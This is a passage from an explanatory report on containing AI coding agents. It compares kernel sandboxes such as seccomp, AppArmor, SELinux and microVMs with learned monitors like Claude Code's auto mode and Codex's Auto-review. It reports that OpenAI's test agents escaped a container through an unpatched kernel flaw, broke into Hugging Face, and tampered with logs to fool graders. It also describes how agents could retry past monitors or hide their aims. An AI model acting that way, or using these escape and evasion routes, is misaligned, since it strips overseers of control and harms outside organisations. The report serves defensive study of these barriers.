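| e2b | Firecracker microVM | 55 | 7 | 2 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | No filter | 11 | 0 |
| daytona | Ordinary container | No filter | 11 | 4 |
| arrakis | MicroVM | Filter on 32 of 33 threads; number unknown | 12 | 1 |

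For comparison, Docker's current default filter unconditionally allows 361 system calls. The filters on e2b and gVisor can be much tighter because they apply only to the isolation software. Firecracker used 13 different system calls in the tests, whether the code inside printed a line of text or loaded a data analysis library.

A risky kernel feature that an agent can reach isn't necessarily exploitable. In a microVM, the feature may also belong to the guest's own kernel, and an agent that exploits it there still has to escape the virtual machine. The same count of risky features is therefore more worrying for daytona, whose containers use the host's kernel, than for microsandbox.

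The zero for microsandbox isn't reassuring either, because Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no sign that its developers or anyone else had systematically searched its isolation software for flaws. They left it out of their ranking on this measure.

None of the five products applied an AppArmor profile by default. The researchers couldn't test SELinux because the machine ran Ubuntu, which uses AppArmor. An administrator could add a profile to the three microVM products by changing how they start. gVisor discards a profile even if the administrator asks for one, and daytona runs its containers with a privileged setting that turns off AppArmor and seccomp. Many people who run agents in these products probably have no mandatory access control around those agents.

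### Patches that come late or go unnoticed

The Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws in the two years that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined, or nearly five a day. Most would not help an agent in a sandbox, but administrators still have to install the fixes for the few that would, usually without knowing in advance which ones they are.

The developers of isolation software generally release a fix on the day they announce a flaw, but products built on that software took between zero and more than 471 days to adopt newer versions. The self-hosted version of e2b installed a Firecracker release that e2b had chosen 399 days earlier. An operator can therefore buy a well-designed sandbox that runs outdated isolation software.

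On May 13, 2026, researchers published a kernel flaw called Fragnesia together with a working exploit, and webhosting.today (2026) found no patched kernel the next day. LinuxTeck's *Fragnesia* adds that a security fix released only days earlier had made the flaw exploitable. In the meantime, administrators could turn off the affected features or restrict user namespaces. Ubuntu machines that used AppArmor to restrict these namespaces already had partial protection, so a mandatory access control rule can help before a patch exists.

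Other fixes exist but don't look important. Developers repaired CVE-2026-53362 and the related CVE-2026-53366 at about the same time, but only later learned that the second was exploitable. Solar Designer (2026) points out in *CVE-2026-53362, CVE-2026-53366* that distributors who copy individual fixes into older kernels needed to check that they had both. Two of the escapes in the Trail of Bits test also relied on bugs whose fixes nobody had marked as security updates. A model can search the public record of changes to a program for such fixes, which few human attackers have the patience to do.

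Official warnings can also come late. On August 27, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added CVE-2026-53362 to its catalog of flaws known to be under attack, according to Corgea (2026). OpenAI's agents had used the flaw 39 days earlier. An organization that runs capable agents can't wait for a CISA listing, and should probably install kernel updates within days of their release, whether or not the release notes mention security.

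### Layers that don't share a kernel

In a sandbox that combines SELinux, seccomp, Landlock and namespaces, the same kernel enforces all four. If an administrator makes a mistake in the SELinux policy, the other three may still stop the agent, but if the agent takes over the kernel, all four fail together.

This is why Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as Marchand and colleagues report, doesn't consider container separation a strong enough boundary by itself. It recommends at least a hypervisor, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove privileges the code doesn't need.

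Anthropic's experience is the best evidence from everyday use that established barriers hold. The hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor it used proved dependable, while its own proxy failed. But Anthropic doesn't report how often anyone seriously attacked these barriers in its products. Its account, from May 2026, also predates the Trail of Bits test and the Hugging Face intrusion, and doesn't mention SELinux or AppArmor.

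OpenAI has moved toward separate kernels. On July 20, the day after its agents took over the machine Artifactory ran on, OpenAI required every workload in the affected research environment to run in a microVM and at first blocked all outgoing connections. The "Confined execution and defense in depth" part of its longer-term plan requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code. In this design, OpenAI assumes that an agent may take over a workload, a service or a whole machine, and says that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust."

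The incident partly supports this approach. The July 9 agent had root in the surrounding virtual machine, but OpenAI's network controls still blocked its direct connection, presumably because OpenAI enforced them somewhere the agent didn't control. The agent later got out through Artifactory.

However, microVMs around the agents would not necessarily have prevented the kernel attack of July 19. The agents used the flaw to escape Artifactory's container and take over the kernel beneath it. To stop the attack, OpenAI would have had to patch that kernel or put Artifactory in a virtual machine as well. Its plan covers such services, and also includes sensors on the host machines to detect attempts to gain privileges and regular attacks by OpenAI's own models to test whether the barriers still work.

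Mandatory access control may be most useful in a design like this if administrators apply it to the software around the agent as well as to the agent. A print service, a package service and a hypervisor each have a narrow job, so an administrator can write a tight policy for them without knowing what the agent will do next. In the Trail of Bits test, the AppArmor restriction that worked was on a print service. An agent that escaped its virtual machine would still face a similar policy around the hypervisor, enforced by a kernel it hadn't yet attacked.

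None of these tests tested a current model against a fully patched kernel with a tight seccomp filter and a narrow mandatory policy, so nobody has shown publicly how long that combination would hold. It is probably a strong barrier to an agent that isn't trying to escape. But operators should assume that an agent as capable and persistent as those at OpenAI can take over a kernel that is a few weeks out of date. An operator who can't guarantee faster updates needs a second kernel between such an agent and anything valuable.

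## Whether anyone can write a tight enough policy

A fully patched kernel enforces whatever policy it has, including one that lets an agent read Ana's cloud keys. Somebody has to work out which files, programs and network destinations the agent's work requires, and then allow little else. Most people do this by running the program and recording what it tries to use.

### Learning a policy from a log

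The procedure is much the same for SELinux and AppArmor:

1. The administrator creates a rough policy in SELinux's permissive mode or AppArmor's complain mode.
2. She runs the program and tries every feature that people will need.
3. A tool turns the logged refusals into proposed rules. For SELinux this is audit2allow, and for AppArmor it is aa-logprof.
4. She accepts, narrows or rejects the proposed rules.
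5. She switches to enforcing mode, and returns to the log when something breaks.

AppArmor's aa-genprof tool guides an administrator through creating a profile for a single program. SUSE, which sells a version of Linux, documents a less automated method for applications that keep running after a restart. With this method, the administrator updates all the machine's profiles together. The Debian Handbook calls creating a profile "rather easy" but adds that most programs don't have one.

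The fourth step is the difficult one because the tools can detect that a program asked for a file, but not whether it should have it. In a 2007 argument over SELinux and AppArmor on the Linux kernel's mailing list, Karl MacMillan wrote that the hard part of both was understanding what access to allow, and that the policy language mattered little in comparison. Wagner (2007), in *Re: AppArmor FAQ*, replied that the kernel should include both, which it now does. MacMillan's point applies equally to Landlock and to an agent's sandbox settings.

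### Three reasonable exceptions

Suppose Ana's agent runs under an AppArmor profile that lets it use the programs in /usr, write in her project and connect to one address. She asks it to build the project, and the build fails three times.

The first time, the build needs to write generated code to /home/ana/shared, which several of her projects use. The file names change with every build, so she allows the whole directory. The agent can now alter code that her other projects run, and those projects run outside the profile.

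Next, the build tool needs its cache of downloaded packages in /home/ana/.cache. The names there are long and unpredictable, so Ana uses a wildcard again. Firefox often keeps its cache in the same directory, so the agent can now read copies of web pages she has visited.

Finally, a package is missing from the cache and the build has to download it. The package site uses many addresses and changes them often. Ana gives up on listing them and allows connections to port 443 anywhere. Her profile has gained three lines:

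```
/home/ana/shared/** rw,
/home/ana/.cache/** rw,
network inet stream peer=(port=443),
```

Each line allows something the build needs. But the second and third together let the agent read pages from Ana's browser and send them to any web server. Someone reviewing the third request would see a package download, and would notice the problem only if they remembered the second.

Ana could have been more careful by allowing only the build tool's own part of the cache, giving the agent a private copy of the shared code, and sending its downloads through a proxy that recognizes the package site by name. But all of this takes more time and knowledge than accepting a suggested rule when she is trying to get a build to finish.

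Policies can widen the same way in products designed for agents. When a command in Claude Code needs a new host, the user can approve that host permanently, even if it is as broad as github.com.

### What happened when people tried

Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011), in *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*, tested how well people could write policies. Their 39 participants were mostly information technology students and members of a Linux group and a security association. Each participant used SELinux, AppArmor and FBAC-LSM in random order, for up to about an hour each. One of the researchers had created FBAC-LSM. Its users choose descriptions such as "Web Browser" or "Game" and fill in settings such as the download folder, and the system supplies the detailed rules.

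Participants had to confine two programs. One was the Opera web browser, which still had to browse, chat and download files. The other was a Tetris-like game from an untrusted website, which the researchers had modified to attempt things a game should not do, such as reading the system's password file.

The table gives the results for Opera. The percentages are shares of everyone whose machine the researchers could assess.

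| | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines assessed | 31 | 38 | 39 |
| Had an enforced policy | 7 (23%) | 25 (66%) | 35 (90%) |
| Had an enforced policy under which Opera still ran | 3 (10%) | 14 (37%) | 34 (87%) |
| Average usability rating, out of 100 | 35 | 55 | 70 |

Ten of the AppArmor users had written a profile for Opera but left it in complain mode, and they may well have thought the browser was confined. SELinux often didn't log everything that Opera needed to start. Users could set it to log everything, but then they had to search through many unrelated messages.

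The game is the better guide to what might happen with an agent, because it misbehaved while participants were writing its policy. On 28 of the 38 AppArmor machines, it could still read the password file afterward. The researchers had loosened the ordinary permissions so that only the policy could stop it. Eleven machines had no enforced profile for the game, so at least 17 of the 27 enforced profiles allowed the access. AppArmor had listed the game's requests for approval, and some participants clicked "Allow" as fast as they could. Some security professionals and Linux administrators noticed nothing suspicious.

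The study is old, and its participants were mostly new to these tools, so specialists would probably do better today. The researchers had an interest in FBAC-LSM, though they didn't tell participants who had made it. The SELinux results for the game mean little because an existing rule prevented 22 participants from confining it. The Opera figures may overstate how well SELinux did, since they leave out seven machines that froze at startup, apparently because of rules the participants had written.

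Even experienced developers can write policies that are too loose. In *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) gave seven developers who had already used seccomp an hour to write a filter for a 115-line program that checks whether a server is reachable and logs the result. Six produced working filters, which allowed between 9 and 27 system calls. Two of the six had copied the output of a tool that records a program's system calls, and their filters allowed 15 calls that the program didn't need, including one that starts other programs.

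One of those two had ChatGPT write the filter. ChatGPT's first version allowed every system call. After he corrected that, the program kept crashing when it tried to rename a full log file, because the recording had ended before the file filled up. He took longer than anyone else who finished. As Alhindi and Hallett say, seven people are too few for general conclusions. A current model could also find the renaming step by reading the program's code, but it can't do the same for an agent, because the agent hasn't yet written most of the commands it will run.

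### How large a full policy is

Few administrators write an SELinux policy from scratch. Most add to the one that came with the system, which is already very large. *Policy Description Language for Authorization using Logic-Based Programming* (2026) reports that the simplified policy individual users get by default has nearly 40,000 lines of access rules. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *USEC*, report that the SELinux policy for UOS V25, a Chinese version of Linux, has 320 modules and 5,428 rules that assign labels to files.

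A new domain for an agent has to fit with all of this. Jiang and colleagues describe a company that wants only its own program to use a data directory. The company has to invent new types, label the directory correctly on every version of Linux it supports, and connect its types to domains that other people defined. If a later update moves the directory or renames one of those domains, the company may have to edit several modules.

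Jiang and colleagues report that many businesses avoid the work by turning SELinux off. One of their examples is a Dell storage program that wouldn't start while SELinux was enforcing its policy, even though the ordinary permissions were correct. An administrator who needs the storage back can disable SELinux in a minute, but finding the missing rule may take days.

USEC, their replacement, attaches rules to the resources that need protection. For each protected file, the policy lists who may read, write or run it. On UOS V25 this takes 11 modules, and the system was running on more than 8 million business machines by early 2025. Some of the researchers work for UnionTech, which makes UOS.

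This approach suits agents in that Ana knows where her keys are, even though she can't predict her agent's next task. ContractWarden's settings for sensitive files rely on the same knowledge. But USEC leaves anything Ana doesn't list to ordinary permissions, so a secret she forgets has no extra protection.

### An agent's next task

A month of logs shows nearly everything a web server needs, but a log of Ana's past requests is a poor guide to her next one. Wang and Zheng write that agent behavior "is generated, not known in advance." An agent might build a website on Monday, convert a video on Tuesday and repair a database on Wednesday.

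A policy learned from a log also permanently allows whatever the agent did during the recording. If a web page tricks the agent into reading Ana's keys while the profile is in complain mode, the kernel allows it, and aa-logprof later proposes a rule that permits it. Ana may find that rule harder to reject than the participants in 2011 should have found theirs, because a game has no use for a password file, while a coding agent sometimes has a good reason to read credentials. She could at least record on a disposable machine with fake keys, so that a mistake at this stage does no harm.

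Agents also tend to collect permissions. If several MCP servers, the programs that give an agent extra tools, share one sandbox, the sandbox has to allow everything that any of them needs. *MCP-38* (2026) points out that someone who manipulates the agent then gets all of those permissions. The permissions also grow over time, because developers request more when they add features and don't remove the ones they no longer need when they drop features.

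An administrator could apply one strict policy to every task, without exceptions. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much this hinders agents. They gave 12 models 89 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each, first as root with no restrictions, then as an ordinary user, and finally under a strict policy. The strict policy allowed a fixed list of network destinations, made most of the file system read-only and prevented the agent from regaining root.

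Every model succeeded less often under the strict policy and cost more to run. The drop in success rate ranged from 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5 to 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. Grok 4.5's small drop came with a 167 percent increase in cost per task. For some models, losing root access caused most of the drop. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 71.9 percent of attempts as root, 56.6 percent as an ordinary user and 53.9 percent under the full policy.

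Only seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strict policy, because they required something it forbade. In 32 others, the benchmark's own solution no longer worked, but Davidovich and colleagues found another that did. The agents often failed to find a working solution, and either ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer. They had not been told about the policy and treated each refusal as an ordinary error, so agents that knew the rules might do better.

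These results are fairly encouraging for strict policies, because most of the tasks remained possible even though they came from a benchmark that normally doesn't restrict agents. Still, a user whose agent now fails an additional one in every six or seven tasks will probably ask for exceptions.

### Sharing the work of writing rules

Experts can write a profile once for everyone who uses a program. FBAC-LSM did well in 2011 largely because its creators had already written the detailed rules. But a mistake in a shared profile reaches everyone too. The "Web Browser" description accidentally included Firefox's private files, so Opera could read them on 38 of the 39 machines. Correcting the description would have fixed all the policies that used it. The SELinux rule that kept participants from confining the game was also ready-made, and it didn't protect against any of the attacks in the study.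 A shared profile for coding agents has to work for projects its authors have never seen, which pushes them toward broad rules.

In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) give each MCP server its own policy. Their system uses the server's source code to generate a list of the files, networks and secrets it needs, similar to a phone app's permissions, and then confines the server to that list. They generated lists for 96 servers and sent them to the developers for review. Of the lists whose developers replied, 80.9 percent were correct as written. Enforcement added 0.6 milliseconds on average.

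When each tool has its own policy, a flaw in a weather tool no longer exposes Ana's files. But the agent can still read a file with one tool and send its contents with another, without either tool violating its policy. Bühler and colleagues also assume that the agent itself behaves as intended, so we can learn little from their results about a misaligned one.

In a large organization, a central team can set the minimum restrictions and let other teams adapt the rest. Red Hat describes OpenShell this way, with a baseline that teams can extend but not weaken. Central administrators then don't have to approve every package site, but developers still have to judge the new rules their agents propose.

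Claude Code merges the lists of writable directories from every level of its settings, so if a company allows one directory and a developer adds another, the agent can write to both. A developer can also permit reading inside a directory that the company has blocked, unless the company turns on allowManagedReadPathsOnly. A project's settings file can add entries too, so anyone reviewing the policy has to read that file.

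### Policies that language models draft

Language models can do much of the tedious work of writing a policy. *Automatic generation of AppArmor security policies based on large language models* describes a method that analyzes a program's code, runs as much of the program as possible to collect logs, and gives both to a model along with a few example policies. Covering more of the code would help with omissions like the log file that nobody saw being renamed. The method suits a program with fixed code, such as a compiler the agent uses, better than it suits the agent itself.

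Gong and colleagues had a model write the policies for CSAgent, their system that ties each rule to a function and a user's intent. They first tested consistency by having a model write policies several times for the same functions. The average similarity was about 0.76, even with the model's randomness set to zero. The policies' structure was nearly the same each time, at 0.91, but their meaning varied more, at 0.60. If a model wrote a new policy for every request, two users making the same request could therefore get different protection.

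CSAgent avoids this by generating its policies during development, when people can still correct them. The draft policies let through 0.11 percent of the attacks in a test of command-line agents and 1.21 percent in a test on Android phones. After one round of revision, CSAgent blocked them all. The revision came after those attacks had succeeded, so this result doesn't show how CSAgent would handle new ones.

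Gong and colleagues compare a completely correct policy to software without bugs, and expect developers to keep improving their policies from users' feedback. CSAgent asks the user whenever it blocks an action, and each time she overrules it, the developers learn that a rule may be too strict. But they find out about a wrongly allowed action only if she notices and reports it. Over time, their revisions may loosen the policy for the same reason that Ana's profile grew.

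### Who checks a generated policy

A policy can pass a software validity check and still be wrong. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found that models sometimes leave out a condition, such as a requirement that the user own the document, which makes the rule too broad but still grammatically valid. The models also often left out explicit deny rules, and automated checks of the policy's code didn't catch the error. These were application policies. In SELinux, the kernel refuses anything that no rule allows, so a missing deny rule matters less, but an overly broad permission is just as dangerous.

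Another possibility is to have a second model write tests. *Reparo* (2026) used models to write both policies for 228 software projects and test requests with the decisions they expected. Two smaller models produced too few usable tests to include in the analysis. Even with capable models, agreement between the policy and the tests shows only that the models interpreted the project the same way. If the project's documents are misleading, both the policy and the tests may be wrong.

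A person can review a policy only if she understands it, and rules that software extracts from logs are hard to read. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026) uses a model to restate them in ordinary language. This would have helped the participants in the 2011 study, some of whom couldn't judge a rule from a file name. But the kernel enforces the original rule, so the reviewer has to trust that the translation is accurate.

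A more reliable check is to try something the policy should forbid. Three of the developers in Alhindi and Hallett's study did this, and one found that his filter wasn't stopping anything because he had forgotten to turn it on. Before Ana's agent starts work, a short script in its sandbox could try to read her keys and contact an unlisted host. If the script can do either, the agent shouldn't start. Davidovich and colleagues ran such checks before every attempt and stopped if any restriction was inactive.

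These tests cover only the dangers somebody thought of, but they make the reviewer's job easier, because a list of things that must never happen is much shorter than a list of everything an agent may need. A model could reasonably draft both the policy and the tests, as long as a person decides what goes on the list of things that must never happen and the agent can't edit it.

### When the sandbox doesn't start

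A tight policy does nothing if the agent's commands run outside it. By default, if Claude Code's sandbox can't start, Claude Code displays a warning and carries on without it. That makes some sense for a developer who is watching the screen, but during an unattended run, nobody may see the warning until the work is finished. An administrator can change the default by setting sandbox.failIfUnavailable to true, which Anthropic intends for organizations that require sandboxing.

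Commands can also run outside the sandbox even when it is working, because Claude can retry a failed command with the dangerouslyDisableSandbox option. The approval request reaches the user just after the command has failed, when she has the most reason to say yes. Setting allowUnsandboxedCommands to false makes Claude Code ignore the option.

Even then, commands listed in excludedCommands still run outside the sandbox. Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox, so Anthropic suggests adding it to the list. That can be a large exception, because a program that controls Docker can often control the whole machine. Anthropic warns that letting sandboxed commands reach Docker's control socket would effectively give them access to the host. An administrator who wants the sandbox to be the last barrier should set failIfUnavailable to true and allowUnsandboxedCommands to false, keep Docker off the exclusion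 list, and run tasks that need Docker in a separate virtual machine.

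## How learned monitors compare

If Ana wants her agent to publish her code, even a tight policy has to let it use GitHub. The kernel can't distinguish an ordinary update from one that overwrites a colleague's work. A learned monitor can sometimes tell them apart because it reads the command and Ana's request before the command runs.

For many developers, a monitor may also be the only barrier. Claude Code's operating-system sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic. Interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code now start by default in auto mode, in which a monitor reviews actions in the user's place.

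### What auto mode reads and when it decides

Claude Code consults its monitor, which Anthropic calls a classifier, only after two quicker checks. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the order:

1. Claude Code applies the fixed rules that the user or her organization has written. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule prompts the user, and an allow rule usually lets the action run.
2. It approves most reads, and edits to files in the working directory, except for changes to protected files such as Git's records and Claude Code's own settings.
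3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests.

In auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to run any code, since they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Anthropic found that about half of active command-line users had written an allow rule by June 2026, and many of the rules were this broad. Narrower rules stay in force, but Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that even these can let a destructive argument through unreviewed. It describes a setting that sends every shell command to the classifier.

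The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose and all tool results, where planted instructions would normally arrive. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized, when it also received the prose and tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

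The drawback is that the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If Claude tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked the number up or invented it.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is told to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word answer. If it flags an action, the second stage takes the same input, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of overeager ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. If Anthropic had shipped the first stage alone, the monitor would have missed less than half as many overeager actions but raised about 20 times as many false alarms.

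A separate detector scans tool results before Claude reads them and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. An attacker has to get past this detector and then steer Claude toward an action that the classifier, which never receives the planted text, will accept.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the refusal with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In a run with nobody to ask, Claude continues without the blocked action, according to Anthropic. If the classifier returns no usable result, Claude Code denies the action, which is the fail-safe default Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. When its sandbox can't start, Claude Code does the opposite by default and lets actions proceed.

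### Codex's reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's Auto-review has a narrower job, which is mainly to judge Codex's requests to go beyond its sandbox, such as a blocked network connection or an edit outside the project. Codex runs most commands inside the sandbox without review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with figures from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without the reviewer, Codex would have had to interrupt the user for all 720 requests.

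According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls with their output, and the proposed action, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make read-only lookups, so it might be able to check whether a job number is real. But tool output can carry planted instructions, and an agent's messages can contain persuasive excuses, so Anthropic removed both from its monitor's input.

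After a refusal, Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reasons and tells it not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. It interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

### What the published figures measure

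The companies tested their monitors on different actions, so the table doesn't show which monitor is better.

| Monitor | What the test used | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | – |
| Auto mode | 1,000 generated attempts to steal data | 5.7% | – |
| Auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | – | 0.4% |
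| Auto mode, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands | 11% | – |
| Auto-review | Generated overeager actions | 9.7% | – |
| Auto-review | Generated prompt injections | 0.7% | – |
| Auto-review | Real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved | – | 0.9% |

Anthropic says auto mode catches about 83 percent of overeager actions. That figure comes from the first row, where the classifier missed about nine of the 52. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterward. The set therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

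Most blocks could be mistakes even though the false-alarm rates are low. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful. A monitor with auto mode's rates would block about 8 of the harmful actions and 40 of the harmless ones, so five of every six blocks would be wrong. This is tolerable because a false alarm usually requires one retry. Some of the false alarms in the last row may also have been correct refusals, because users approve nearly everything and could have approved some harmful requests.

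Anthropic also compared auto mode with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused these commands 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

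The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may do better with their own files. Anthropic was also arguing for a new default. Still, the difference is so large that auto mode is very probably a better reviewer than a tired user. It may not be better than a careful one, and Anthropic tells users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

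Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But users chose the mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and a model graded the harm.

### The hundredth attempt

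A trained defense can refuse a request many times and then allow a slightly different version. In the Gray Swan figures from Anthropic, for example, attackers' success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 rose from about 0.1 percent with one attempt to 5 or 6 percent when they could adapt across 100 attempts.

If each of 100 attempts had an independent 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. The measured figure is lower, even though the attackers were adapting. Some targets may have resisted every attempt while others were easy, but rounding in the 0.1 percent figure could alone explain the difference. Making 100 attempts instead of one still raised an attacker's chance of success roughly 50-fold.

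A fixed rule produces the same decision each time a request is repeated, so persistence helps an agent only if it finds a different route, such as a permitted channel or a flaw in the kernel.

Auto mode and Auto-review limit repeated refusals partly because a persistent agent might eventually get past the monitor. The limits help, but still allow several attempts. If a monitor missed 17 percent of attempts at random, an agent with three tries would succeed at least once 43 percent of the time. The real figure is probably lower for similar attempts, because a monitor that recognizes one version of a command will often recognize the next.

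A newer test, which Trajectory Labs ran for Anthropic, found better resistance. Across 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times, no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 percent without auto mode, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with Auto-review. The difference could come from the reviewer, the sandbox, or both. Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. The attackers prepared their attacks against the older Opus 4.7, so attacks adapted to the newer models might succeed despite the zero result.

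### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards its customers get so that it could measure the models' full ability. When OpenAI later ran Auto-review on recorded runs from the incident, in preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI also reports that its current monitor of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

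These findings make it likely that monitors would have flagged something. An agent needs many steps to break into another company, and a monitor that catches most of them is unlikely to miss them all. But OpenAI doesn't report how many runs it tested or how often the same monitors raise false alarms on ordinary research. It also expanded its monitoring of reasoning after the incident, when it already knew what to look for.

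A recording can't show what the agents would have done after a refusal. When OpenAI blocked one route in early July, the agents found another within about two days. Auto-review normally judges only requests to leave the sandbox, but much of the activity went through Artifactory, the package service that agents were allowed to use. OpenAI doesn't explain which recorded actions would have reached Auto-review in normal use.

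In another experiment, OpenAI gave the models the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use, and their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by more than 99 percent. The experiment measured the models' behavior rather than a monitor's performance, but it suggests that the most effective safeguard for ordinary use may be one that makes dangerous attempts rarer.

OpenAI got a warning on June 27, two weeks before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems, when a security tool detected something scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

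An earlier alert from a better monitor might have gotten the same response. Under a procedure OpenAI has since introduced, responders are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. A kernel rule doesn't need a responder because it blocks the request whether or not anyone understands what the request means. Auto mode and Auto-review also block actions directly, which is an important advantage over a monitor that only sends alerts.

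### What each can catch

Monitors can recognize harm that depends on what a request means to somebody else's system. Anthropic gives three examples from its own staff's use of auto mode:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of containers, and had lined up deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors.
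- When a user asked for read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

The classifier blocked all three. A kernel rule probably couldn't have, because the agent needed the same kinds of services for its legitimate work.

The kernel has the advantage once a command is running, because a monitor reviews commands only before they run. Anthropic tells its classifier to consider the contents of any script the agent wrote, which appear in earlier tool calls. But if a script was already in the project, the classifier may receive only its name.

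Some harm gets past both the kernel and the learned monitors, such as a security flaw that Ana's agent writes into her login page. The kernel allows the edit, auto mode allows it without consulting the classifier, and Auto-review doesn't check it because it stays inside the sandbox. Anthropic argues that people can review such edits later through version control, which records every change. That works only if somebody reads the changes before the page goes online.

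### Rules, judgments and their costs

Ana can work out from her AppArmor profile how it will handle any request, but she can't do this with a classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with attacks inserted into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the results to improve the classifier. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never received, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. The update was worthwhile, but users couldn't assume that the classifier would still refuse a request it had refused before.

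An organization can give the classifier "hard deny" rules, which neither the user's wishes nor any exception can override. But administrators write these rules in ordinary sentences, so they work only if the classifier recognizes when one applies. Anthropic therefore recommends a separate kind of deny rule for actions that must never happen, which Claude Code applies before consulting the classifier.

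Users can also set a limit in conversation, for example by telling Claude not to publish anything until they have reviewed it. The classifier enforces such limits, but it finds them by rereading the conversation. When a conversation gets long, Claude Code shortens it, and the message that set the limit may disappear.

Every review takes time and computing power. Auto mode sends part of the conversation and the proposed action to a language model, Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and waits for the answer. A kernel check adds far less delay. The overhead matters most for agents that run many short commands. Claude Code reduces it by skipping the model's review for reads and ordinary project edits.

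Auto mode works immediately, while an SELinux policy for a new agent can take days to set up. But monitors need policies too. By default, the classifier treats only the current project and the places where its code is already stored as trusted, so companies have to describe their other trusted systems or accept more false alarms. Anthropic has added to the classifier's default list of blocked actions in at least seven releases, and someone had to think of each addition, much as an administrator has to think of each file that needs protection.

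Explanations for refusals vary more by product than by type of barrier. A kernel usually returns only an error such as "permission denied", but an administrator can trace the refusal to a particular label or path. Auto-review gives written reasons, which help the agent find an acceptable alternative. In OpenAI's own use, Codex found one after more than half of refusals, according to Trębacz and colleagues. Auto mode usually returns only "Blocked by classifier", because its classifier scores an action's severity without writing an explanation. When auto mode does give a reason, Anthropic advises users to treat it as a hint.

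### An agent that hides its aims

Learned monitors depend on the agent's honesty to different degrees, while a kernel rule doesn't depend on it. Auto mode's classifier never reads the agent's justifications, so a model with hidden aims can't use them to persuade it, but the model can still choose actions that look innocent. Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review isn't a defense against a scheming model, meaning one that strategically hides its aims. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

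Monitoring an agent's reasoning could expose a plan before any single action looks suspicious, if the agent writes the plan down. The agents in the Hugging Face incident sometimes tried to trick the automated graders, for instance by tampering with their own message logs, and OpenAI found that they described these attempts openly in their reasoning. None of the attempts it observed altered the records that its monitors read. A model that revealed less in its reasoning might be harder to catch.

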